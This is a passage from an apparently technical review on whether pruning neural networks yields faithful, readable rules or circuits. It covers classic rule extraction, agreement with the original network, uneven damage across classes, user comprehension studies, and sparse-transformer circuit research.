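
Studies from the 1990s usually found that accuracy was kept. Setiono and Liu claimed only that their rules were comparable with those of decision trees in accuracy, number and length. Their later experiments with NeuroLinear, which were better designed than most, found that it produced fewer rules than C4.5rules but did not find it more accurate.

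It is doubtful that neural networks predict better than simpler models on data in tables, and the case for starting with a network rests on that advantage. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that generalised additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when there are few records. These models add up a separate curve for each input, so a reader can plot what each input contributes. The paper also notes that boosted decision trees, which combine many trees, generally outperform deep networks on tables. Boosted trees are hard to read too, but their better performance removes much of the reason for choosing a network.

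Some recent results do favour deriving rules from a trained network over learning them directly from the data. *Making Black-Box Neural Networks Explainable through Rule-set Evolution* (2026) describes an unrelated method, also called NeuroRule, that evolves rules to imitate a trained network. On three clinical benchmarks, these rules were usually more accurate than rules evolved directly from the data. They were usually slightly less accurate than the network itself, but more accurate than it on cases unlike the training data.

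This comparison is more informative than one between a network and C4.5, because it tests similar rules with and without the network. The suggested explanation is that the network's answers are smoother than the original labels. If one patient's label is wrong or unusual, a network that has learned the general pattern may give a more typical answer, which is easier to capture in a rule. But the method doesn't prune the network, so its success supports using a network as a teacher and isn't evidence for pruning.

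*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports a much larger advantage. A decision tree fitted directly to the data was right in 84.4% of cases, five networks were right in over 95%, and the rules extracted from them were right in 92.6% to 94%. A tree tests one input at a time and can do badly when the answer depends on combinations of inputs, so this task may suit networks unusually well. Testing a better-tuned tree or a different readable model on it would be useful.

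Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compared their own rule-extraction method, CORTEX, with others on two networks for each of eight data sets. CORTEX fits a decision tree to a trained network's answers and can count some kinds of mistake more than others. The other methods included Trepan, CART and RxREN, which comes closest to Setiono's approach because it removes unimportant inputs from the network before extracting rules. They found that CORTEX produced fewer and shorter rules on average and was competitive with the other tree-based methods. Short rules evidently don't require a pruned network, although the inventors of the winning method ran the comparison, as in most of this literature.

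Another problem is that rule sets sometimes leave cases undecided. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes rules extracted from networks trained on Adult, a census data set for predicting income. The networks classified about 84.3% to 84.6% of test cases correctly, and the rules 84.5% to 87.2% of the cases they covered. The paper presents this as confirmation that the rules are at least as good as the network on those cases. But the covered cases may be easier than the rest, so the network may also do better on them. A fair test would compare both on the same cases and count the undecided ones separately.

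A network can also be designed to be readable without pruning. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a network of this kind that outperformed other interpretable models and performed comparably to black-box models on several data sets. The network learns features from the inputs, and these are then described with rules. This doesn't work for every feature, and a prediction that uses many features at once is still hard to follow.

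Much of the recent testing still uses the small data sets of the 1990s. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares ways of explaining large collections of decision trees, uses data sets that include 297 heart disease patients from Cleveland, 208 sonar records and 150 iris flowers. Using the same data makes old and new results easier to compare, but classifying just two more of the 150 flowers correctly raises accuracy by more than a percentage point.

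Fitting a shallow decision tree and a sparse linear model to a table of this size takes seconds. Pruning a network is worth the extra work only if the pruned network predicts new cases better than both, or if its rules are noticeably easier to read at the same accuracy.

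## Whose reasoning do the rules describe?

The four rules in the salary and age example describe a network with 17 connections. The network that Lu and colleagues first trained had 356, and they retrained it after every round of pruning, so even the remaining connections have different weights. The rules therefore describe the original network only to the extent that the two networks give the same answers. Equal accuracy doesn't show that they do, because pruning can correct some answers and make just as many others wrong.

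### Measuring the agreement

Each step from the original network to the rules can change some answers. If the pruned network agrees with the original on 96% of cases, and the rules agree with the pruned network on 98%, the rules may agree with the original on only 94%. Setiono and Liu reported matching accuracy for their heart disease rules and pruned network, but matching accuracy does not measure how many answers changed at either step.

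The direct check is to run the original network and the rules on the same new records and count the disagreements. This is easy, but a small test set leaves the true rate of disagreement uncertain. If the two agree on all of *n* records, that rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit is 10% for the 30 test patients in the heart disease example and 0.3% for 1,000 records.

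Even showing that accuracy is unchanged can take more records than the classic data sets contain. Singh gives a formula for the number of test cases needed to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin *m*. If exactly one of the models is right on a share *d* of cases, the number is about

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,d}{m^2}$$

This sample size gives an 80% chance of passing the test if the true difference is zero. For a margin of two percentage points and *d* = 5%, the test needs 773 cases, but the heart disease data set has 297. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original, and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

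Accuracy on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to performance on another. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed language models could keep a similar accuracy on standard tests and still be significantly worse at writing free-form answers. They proposed counting flips, the answers that change between right and wrong when a model is compressed.

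A simpler kind of model shows that pruning can preserve accuracy while changing how the model ranks individual cases. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) describes pruning a readable equation that multiplies the features of a case together, each raised to its own power. The smallest powers were set to zero and the others left unchanged. On card fraud data, pruning hardly changed how well the equation put fraudulent transactions at the top of its ranking (0.677 before, 0.675 after, where 1 is perfect). But the rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.70, which means that, if there were no ties, they put about 15% of all pairs of transactions in opposite orders.

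These results are compatible because only 0.17% of the transactions were fraudulent, so nearly every pair consists of two legitimate ones. Reversing the order of two legitimate transactions doesn't hurt fraud detection, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the original equation rated one honest customer as riskier than another.

### The same answers for different reasons

Two networks can classify every available record the same way and still use different inputs. In Mozer and Smolensky's train problem, described earlier, two rules separate eastbound from westbound trains perfectly. The first classifies a train as eastbound if it has a long car and a triangular load, and the second does so if it has an open car or white wheels.

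The unpruned network used nearly all seven features and followed neither rule. When Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs to two, each run left the features of one rule or the other. This is a complete success by the usual standards, but readers would conclude from the first rule that wheels are irrelevant and from the second that the load is.

The two rules agree on the training trains but not on all possible ones. The four features they use allow 16 combinations, and the rules classify ten of them differently. For example, a train with a long car, a triangular load, no open car and no white wheels is eastbound under the first rule and westbound under the second. We can't tell from either rule how the unpruned network would classify such a train, since its output would depend on almost every feature.

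Something similar may have happened in the salary and age example, where pruning kept the commission input and removed the equivalent input for salaries of at least 75,000. The original network could have used either or both. The choice doesn't change how anyone in the data is classified, but it would matter for a 35-year-old who earned 30,000 without commission. The first extracted rule puts this person in Group A, while the true function puts them in Group B. We can't tell which group the original network would choose without running it.

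Even when a network is as small as possible, its size doesn't show whose reasoning its rules describe. Reed and Marks describe several networks that solve exclusive-or with almost no unnecessary connections and probably generalise differently. They also warn that pruning may remove only redundant parts, leaving the network's response essentially unchanged and its generalisation no better. For a reader who wants to understand the original network, however, an unchanged response is the best possible result.

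A user can look for competing explanations by pruning several times from different starting weights and comparing the rules. Lumadjeng and colleagues made a related check on an equation that has one power for each feature and no hidden units. They selected features once by pruning after training and once by forcing most powers to zero during training. The two methods kept the same features on three of four data sets and nearly the same ones on the fourth. This is reassuring, but such an equation has fewer ways to reach the same answers than a neural network has.

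### The exception that pruning drops

Mozer and Smolensky's rule-plus-exception problem has four on-or-off inputs, A to D. The output should be on if A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. Removing the hidden unit that handles the exception leaves the rule "on if A and B are both on", which is right for 15 of the 16 possible input combinations.

That is 94% accuracy, enough to pass the 90% threshold that Lu and colleagues used. But the output should be on for only five of the 16 inputs, and the pruned network misses one of them. Because it always gets that same input wrong, its accuracy in practice would be 70% if that input made up 30% of the records, and 99% if it made up 1%. At 99%, overall accuracy would give no reason to keep that unit. The remaining rule is easy to read but doesn't show that the original network detected an exception.

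Larger networks can lose cases in a similar way. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Sara Hooker and colleagues used photographs in 1,000 classes to train 30 image classifiers at each level of magnitude-based pruning. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a different most common answer after pruning.

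| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| None, but weights stored at half precision | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Removing 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, but for 372 classes the change in accuracy was significantly larger or smaller than the average. The average loss among classes that got worse was far larger than the average gain among those that improved.

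The evidence is much weaker for light pruning. At 30% pruning, 68 of the 1,000 classes passed the statistical test, not far above the 50 or so that would pass by luck if pruning affected all classes equally, since each had a 5% chance. Storing weights at half precision hardly alters a network's calculations, yet it changed more answers than removing 30% of the weights did. Much of the disagreement at 30% pruning probably comes from borderline images on which any two groups of networks might differ.

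The images on which pruning changed the answer were also hard for people. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 participants to describe a sample of 1,230 images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. A fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, was required for 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. A changed answer on a mislabelled photograph isn't necessarily a loss, but in a medical or credit data set, the hard cases may be the ones for which people most want an explanation.

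*Sparse but Not Simpler* gives another reason to be cautious about small changes. In the vision transformer it studied, extra training without pruning typically changed the accuracy of individual classes by 5.3 percentage points. Pruning 70% of the weights on top of that changed it by 5.7. Each class had only 50 test images, so much of this is noise. At 90% pruning, however, magnitude-based pruning and Wanda damaged largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which would be hard to explain by chance alone.

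### Is uneven damage unavoidable?

Some of the change in a pruned network's behaviour comes from how the pruner chooses which connections to remove. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied small networks that use 39 features of network traffic to classify it as harmless or as one of 33 kinds of attack. Removing the smallest 80% of weights from each layer of a convolutional network reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points and seriously damaged its recognition of 17 of the 34 classes. The pruned network still flagged attacks, but often as the wrong kind, and it raised about twice as many false alarms as the original.

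The cause was the network's small first layer. Pruning left only 38 of its 192 weights, which cut off nearly half of its 64 filters from the input. Most of the damage disappeared when Biswas left that layer unpruned, or used one limit on weight size for the whole network instead of removing a fixed share of each layer. The score that counts every class equally then fell by only 0.013, compared with 0.271 before. Setiono's tests also use a fixed limit on size, so they should be less prone to this fault. Most pruning procedures that check accuracy would also have stopped at a drop of 16 points, although the drop would not have shown which classes had suffered.

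Overall accuracy can improve while one group gets worse results. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that removing two layers from a speech recogniser reduced the share of wrong words from 21.6% to 21.1%. For Black speakers, who already had the highest error rate, errors rose by about 3% in relative terms. Removing six layers raised the overall error rate to 32.0%, which was within the study's 40% limit for usability. However, the rate was 42.8% for Black speakers and 22.2% for Asian speakers.

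*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports a larger contrast. After the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights of the language model Mistral-7B, the model's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, while a score for social bias rose by 83.7%. Percentage increases on two different scales are hard to compare, so the gap may look larger than it is. But the small rise in perplexity would not have alerted anyone to the change in bias.

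These networks are far larger than Setiono's or have many more classes, so pruning may harm his less. Hooker and colleagues found significant changes in only one or two of ten classes on an easier set of photographs. With a small table of data, the user can also read every record whose answer changed, which is a better safeguard than any summary figure. If pruning changes the answer for 3% of 1,000 records, there are only 30 to read.

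### Putting the pruned network to use

Much of this no longer applies if the owner discards the original network and uses the pruned one. The two networks then don't need to agree, because the rules describe the classifier that makes the decisions. Mozer and Smolensky were willing to give up some accuracy for simplicity, which makes most sense in this setting.

The rules are exact only if they match the pruned network on every possible input. Clustering the activations can change a classification, so the match needs checking. It is safer to use the rules themselves as the classifier and discard both networks. Lumadjeng and colleagues applied the same principle when they measured the accuracy of each simplified form by its own predictions rather than those of the full equation.

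Using the rules directly also makes lost exceptions easier to restore. Once someone notices that "on if A and B are both on" fails when all four inputs are off, they can add the exception as a second rule, and the rule set is still short. Restoring the exception in the pruned network would mean adding a hidden unit and retraining.

But this reply doesn't help someone who must explain a decision the original network has already made, or an auditor inspecting a classifier already in use. Even exact rules describe only how the classifier decides. In the train problem, either rule could be put into use and describe its own network exactly, but neither would prove that loads or wheels determine where trains go.

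### Which rules can people use?

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) quotes a definition of comprehensibility as "the ability to understand the logic behind a prediction of a model". The number of connections or rules measures that ability only indirectly, so some researchers have tested people instead.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Johan Huysmans and colleagues found that inexperienced users did better with decision tables than with trees or rules. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, highlights two other results from the same experiment. Users were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger classifiers, which supports pruning. They also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions, such as whether a general statement about the classifier was true,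 than to classify a new case.

The second result is important here because understanding a classifier means being able to answer the harder kind of question. One such question in the salary and age example is whether a person of 60 or over who earns more than 75,000 can ever be in Group A. A reader of the 18-cell table can see that the answer is no by looking at three cells. In the list of rules, the second rule seems to allow it until the reader remembers that nobody with that salary receives commission.

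Piltaver and colleagues also cite research showing that a few long rules are harder to understand than a larger number of short rules with the same total length. They note that people find a classifier harder to understand when it contradicts what they already know. Counting rules doesn't capture either effect. The participants in the earlier experiments were all students, so Piltaver and colleagues proposed including data-mining experts in future studies.

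Mues and colleagues redrew sets of credit-scoring rules as tables. One set had five rules for rejecting applicants and accepted everyone else. The full table for these rules had 192 columns, and merging columns that led to the same decision reduced it to 14. The same process reduced the table for a second data set from 6,600 columns to 11. Unlike pruning, merging columns this way leaves every decision unchanged.

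Each applicant fits exactly one column, so gaps and contradictions are easy to spot. The table also saves work. Savings above €12.40 are enough for acceptance. An applicant with less who wants a second-hand car, works outside one particular sector and has been a client for more than three years is accepted based on those four of the seven facts. With the list, a loan officer would have to check all five rules to be sure that none applied.

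The table also contains an oddity. Among applicants with low savings who want a second-hand car, own no property, work outside that sector and have been clients for three years or less, it accepts those with an income of at most €719 and rejects those with a higher income. A loan officer would probably question this. Running the original network on such applicants would show whether the fault lies in the network or in the extraction of the rules.

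Lumadjeng and colleagues recently tested how people respond to simplified forms of a classifier. They showed 36 people four versions of a loan classifier and a fraud classifier:

- the pruned equation
- a directional rule, such as "predict default when total payment is low", with a phrase for each feature
- a scorecard that adds points for each condition
- a tally that counts how many conditions hold

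Participants rated the last three as easier to understand than the equation. The 14 people who worked in finance or risk preferred the directional rule in 57% of their choices and the scorecard or tally in 29%. The 20 AI researchers preferred the directional rule in 18% and the scorecard or tally in 72%. The groups are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but their preferences clearly differed.

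The participants didn't know how well each version performed. On the loan data, the pruned equation scored 0.885 at ranking defaulters first, the directional rule 0.642, the scorecard 0.329 and the tally 0.300. Random ranking would score about 0.10. The versions that AI researchers liked best had lost most of the equation's predictive power. A scorecard designed for the task might do better, since Lumadjeng and colleagues simply split each feature at its median.

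A different problem with the directional rule is that it looks simpler than it is. For the loan data, the classifier multiplies and divides seven continuous values and compares the result with a limit, so it can predict default for someone who fails one of the rule's seven conditions. But the rule is worded as if all seven must hold. Between 92% and 100% of answers to the comprehension questions were correct, but those questions were only about how a particular condition affected the prediction.

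Explanations that are easy to understand can lead people to conclude too much. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an experiment in which 200 people saw explanations of a classifier for chronic disease, which was a logistic regression for 101 of them and a decision tree for the other 99. Participants often inferred facts that the explanations did not contain, especially from the formats that were easiest to understand. For instance, a plot of how body mass index and glucose affect a prediction doesn't establish that these are the most influential of the seven factors, though a reader may easily assume so.

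Readers can make the same kind of mistake with rules from a pruned network. The four rules in the salary and age example don't mention loan size, so a reader may conclude that it had no influence on the original network. But loan size was connected to every hidden unit in that network and could have changed the decision in a borderline case. A note above the rules could state which network they describe and how often that network agrees with the original on new cases.

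## Does the approach work for deep networks and transformers?

Setiono's procedure doesn't carry over directly to modern networks, which have many layers and up to billions of weights, but its main idea has had more success. Language models trained with very few nonzero weights contain parts small enough for a person to follow, and researchers have used these parts to predict mistakes that the models then made. But removing most of the weights from an image classifier after ordinary training did not make its decisions simpler.

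### What goes wrong with more layers

Lu and colleagues' network had one hidden layer, so they had to replace unit values with input conditions only once. Each additional layer requires another round of replacement. Suppose a class rule names three unit values, and each value can arise in two ways, each requiring three conditions on the previous layer. Replacing the values gives 2³ = 8 rules with up to nine conditions each. Repeating this for another layer gives 8 × 2⁹ = 4,096 rules with up to 27 conditions each, and a third layer brings the total to about 550 billion rules. Many of these rules would contradict themselves or repeat others, as in the salary and age example, but a program would still have to sort through them.

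DeepRED, which Jan Ruben Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, was an early attempt to extract rules from networks with several hidden layers. It uses decision trees to describe each layer in terms of the one before, then merges the descriptions and discards impossible or redundant rules. To keep the task manageable, it can first prune inputs that the network hardly needs, as RxREN does. This helps when a table has many irrelevant columns, but much less when the answer depends a little on every input.

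Images are like that, and a single pixel also means nothing on its own. A reader can interpret a condition on salary, but not "pixel 340 is brighter than 0.6". If someone writes the same digit slightly further to the right, different pixels are bright and the rule no longer applies.

The hidden units may not have clear meanings either, because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a combination of units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced this effect deliberately by training a small language model with unusually readable units, then training a smaller, ordinary layer to imitate one of its layers. Each unit in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original units.

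The mixing of several concepts in one unit may be less of an obstacle than many researchers assumed. They often work around it by training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features that are easier to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own units as with those features.

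Pruning does not seem to separate the mixed concepts. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and David Bau looked at single units in pruned image classifiers and, according to *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found them no easier to interpret.

### Looking for circuits instead of rules

Researchers who study large networks therefore tend to choose one behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it. This is a more modest aim than Setiono's, since a reader learns nothing about the rest of the model from a circuit for closing quotation marks.

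Today's language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Some layers contain hidden units much like Setiono's and process each token separately, while attention layers copy information from one token to another. The nodes of a circuit are the hidden units and the individual channels through which layers read and write. Its connections, also called edges, are the nonzero weights between those nodes.

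Researchers test a circuit by ablating nodes, which means replacing each node's activation with a fixed value, usually its average. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with everything outside it ablated, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is ablated.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models. This is magnitude-based pruning, but unlike in Setiono's loop, a removed weight can return if a later training step makes it large enough.

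The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the loss low with as few nodes as possible. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

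The clearest example decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. Two hidden units in the first layer read the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal makes the model write a double mark, and a negative signal a single one.

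A reader can turn this into the rule "close the string with the mark that opened it". Any programmer would find the rule obvious, but here it comes with a complete account of how the model follows it.

Gao and colleagues also checked that their circuits were necessary for the task. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

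A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that averaging is a poor way to count because a long list lowers the average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list has 40 tokens but still only two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one closing bracket. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused the sparse model to make mistakes.

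This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the circuit led to a prediction about the full model that could have been wrong. But the description is simplified: its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and it leaves out other components with another 1,217 connections. The quotation mark circuit is much cleaner, because its four main components have only 41 connections and the circuit uses nine of them.

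The team worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Gao and colleagues tried forcing each node in a circuit to take one of only two values, much as Lu and colleagues had reduced activations to a few values. This often worked, but among models of the same total size, it generally worked better in those with more nonzero weights. Very sparse weights gave smaller circuits but made their activations harder to treat as yes-or-no conditions.

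### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks.

For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they thought such models were unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the main limitations.

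### Does the circuit do what the model does?

A circuit can pass the sufficiency test without working the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced.

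Drori then pruned the model for a nonsense task, which was to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes for a similar score. The model is very unlikely to have learned a mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts with other uses.

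Another test resembles Mozer and Smolensky's toy trains, where two rules fit all the examples. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy on the original sentences, but many of these produced circuits that almost always failed on the same-gender sentences.

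Part of the problem is normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 20, with a component of 4 towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to a length of 1 reduces that component to 0.2. If pruning leaves a stream of length 1 with a component of 0.4, rescaling doesn't change it, so the circuit ends up with twice the full model's value from a tenth of the original signal. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

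These results apply most directly to Drori's version of the method, which replaced ablated activations with zero instead of the averages that Gao and colleagues used. Drori made the change because zero usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is a good idea. The necessity test gives some protection because it shows that the full model needs the circuit's nodes, but the model may need a node for a different job from the one it does in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues' verified circuits would not solve this either, because a proof that the outputs stay close doesn't show that the intermediate steps are the same.

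In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time instead of ablating nearly the whole model at once. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text.

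Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the increase to 0.009, the rule misses 10% of the effect. The weight's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it scores 80%, above the required minimum of 75%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would account for the whole effect.

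| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that holds on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because those models share a design and training text. They support the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short rule that passed.

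### Pruning a finished vision transformer

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't explain a model that someone already uses. For *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang instead removed weights from a trained model, which takes less compute and is closer to what most people mean by pruning. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights in DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, mostly with Wanda, and retrained the rest for two passes through the training images.

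Retraining alone changes a network, so Zhang also retrained a copy without pruning it, to separate the two effects. The original model classified 83.7% of images correctly, the retrained copy 81.6%, and the model with 70% of its weights removed 80.4%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from retraining. Retraining also accounted for the drop in how well single units distinguished classes. That score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in the retrained copy and 0.791 in the pruned model.

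Pruning did make the weights more modular. Zhang divided the units in each block into groups with strong internal connections and calculated how much of the weight ran between groups. The modularity gap is how much lower this figure is than in copies with shuffled weights. The gap was 0.27 in both dense models, 0.54 after 70% pruning and 1.03 after 90%. Most of the increase at 70% came from which weights were removed, since the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept the same pattern of zeros.

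If modular weights meant simpler decisions, the circuits should have shrunk too. Zhang looked for the circuits behind 100 classes with a corrected version of Gao and colleagues' method. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own answers, right or wrong, and Zhang limited the rescaling effect that Drori had described. Zhang then trimmed the circuits of different models until they all matched their own models' answers equally well.

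The circuits in the models that kept 30% and 10% of their weights had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's circuits. Removing weights at random would give almost the same reductions, 3.3 and 10 times. The circuits did not shrink in number of nodes. The dense model's circuits used 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more, or roughly 420 to 620 extra nodes. Magnitude-based pruning to 70% sparsity added 2.12 points.

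It is less certain that pruning makes circuits larger than that it fails to make them smaller. Ablation of any kind badly damages pruned models, which could make their circuits look larger than they are. When Zhang ablated a random 10% of nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models pruned to 70% kept about half, and those pruned to 90% kept almost none. With a different form of ablation, one of the models pruned to 90% no longer had clearly larger circuits, but none of Zhang's checks found clearly smaller ones.

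Zhang also tested whether the circuits captured what each class depends on. After removing 70% of the weights without retraining, Zhang put back only those between nodes in one class's dense circuit, a few percent of the total. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' predicted probabilities with Wanda and 81% with magnitude-based pruning. Putting back as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when the alligator circuit was restored. So the circuits contain the weights each class depends on, but with about 11,000 nodes each, they are far too large to read.

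### Why are the results so different?

| | Gao and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| When weights become zero | Throughout training | After ordinary training |
| Weights left | As few as 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 or 1 in 10 |
| Task | Choose between two pieces of code | Recognise one of 1,000 classes |
| Main measure of size | Connections | Nodes |
| Circuits compared with dense models | About 16 times smaller | 0.57 to 0.84 points larger |

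Some of the difference comes from the choice of what to count. A sparse model has fewer connections per node, so its circuits can have fewer connections even if they are no simpler, which may account for some of the 16-fold reduction. Drori's replication counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but it used the pruning method that Drori later criticised.

The number of weights left probably matters a great deal. A hidden unit in Zhang's model reads from 768 channels and still has about 77 inputs after 90% of the weights are removed, while a unit in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models has only a few. Lu and colleagues could list the input patterns only once each unit had five inputs or fewer. By that standard, Zhang's models were far from sparse enough to read, and pruning them much further would have ruined them, since accuracy had already fallen to about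 62%.

Zhang's own explanation is that training can organise a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organised. Suppose one hidden unit computes $a + b$ and another $a - b$, so later layers can recover $a$ and $b$ by combining them. A network allowed only two connections during training would do best to put $a$ in one unit and $b$ in the other. But all four weights in the dense version are equally large, so their size doesn't show which two to prune. If pruning removes both connections into the second unit, the first still computes $a + b$, and retraining later layers cannot separate $a$ from $b$.

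Setiono's loop falls between these two approaches. It starts from a dense network, but the penalty and repeated retraining give the network many more chances to reorganise than Zhang's two passes after a single large cut.

Circuit size also depends on the task. A model can choose a quotation mark by looking at one earlier token, but alligators appear in photographs at many angles and distances, so sparse training can't be expected to produce an alligator detector with only 12 nodes. Still, Zhang cites an earlier study in which image networks trained to have separate clusters of weights had smaller circuits for each class.

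There is less evidence about language models pruned after training. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning. In one, Gemma 3 1B, 67% of the features reappeared after the pruning method Wanda removed 30% of the weights, compared with 52% after magnitude-based pruning. Rare features seemed to survive much better than common ones. But the features that survived didn't influence the model's output any more than those that disappeared.

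Much of the agreement behind these survival rates could come from the autoencoders' random starting values, which appear to have been the same before and after pruning. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different starting values shared only about 2% to 4% of their features. Using the same starting values could also explain why rare features, which training seldom changes, survived so well. The study did not measure whether the pruned models were easier to understand.

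### Making an existing model sparse

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with simple translations, called bridges, between the two models' activations at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

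It isn't clear how much we can conclude from such comparisons. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in a logical proof. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of the dense model and a 75% sparse model overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than they would by chance. When they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads (separate units within the attention layers), the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. The measured overlap between two models' circuits can therefore depend on the order in which a program lists tied heads.

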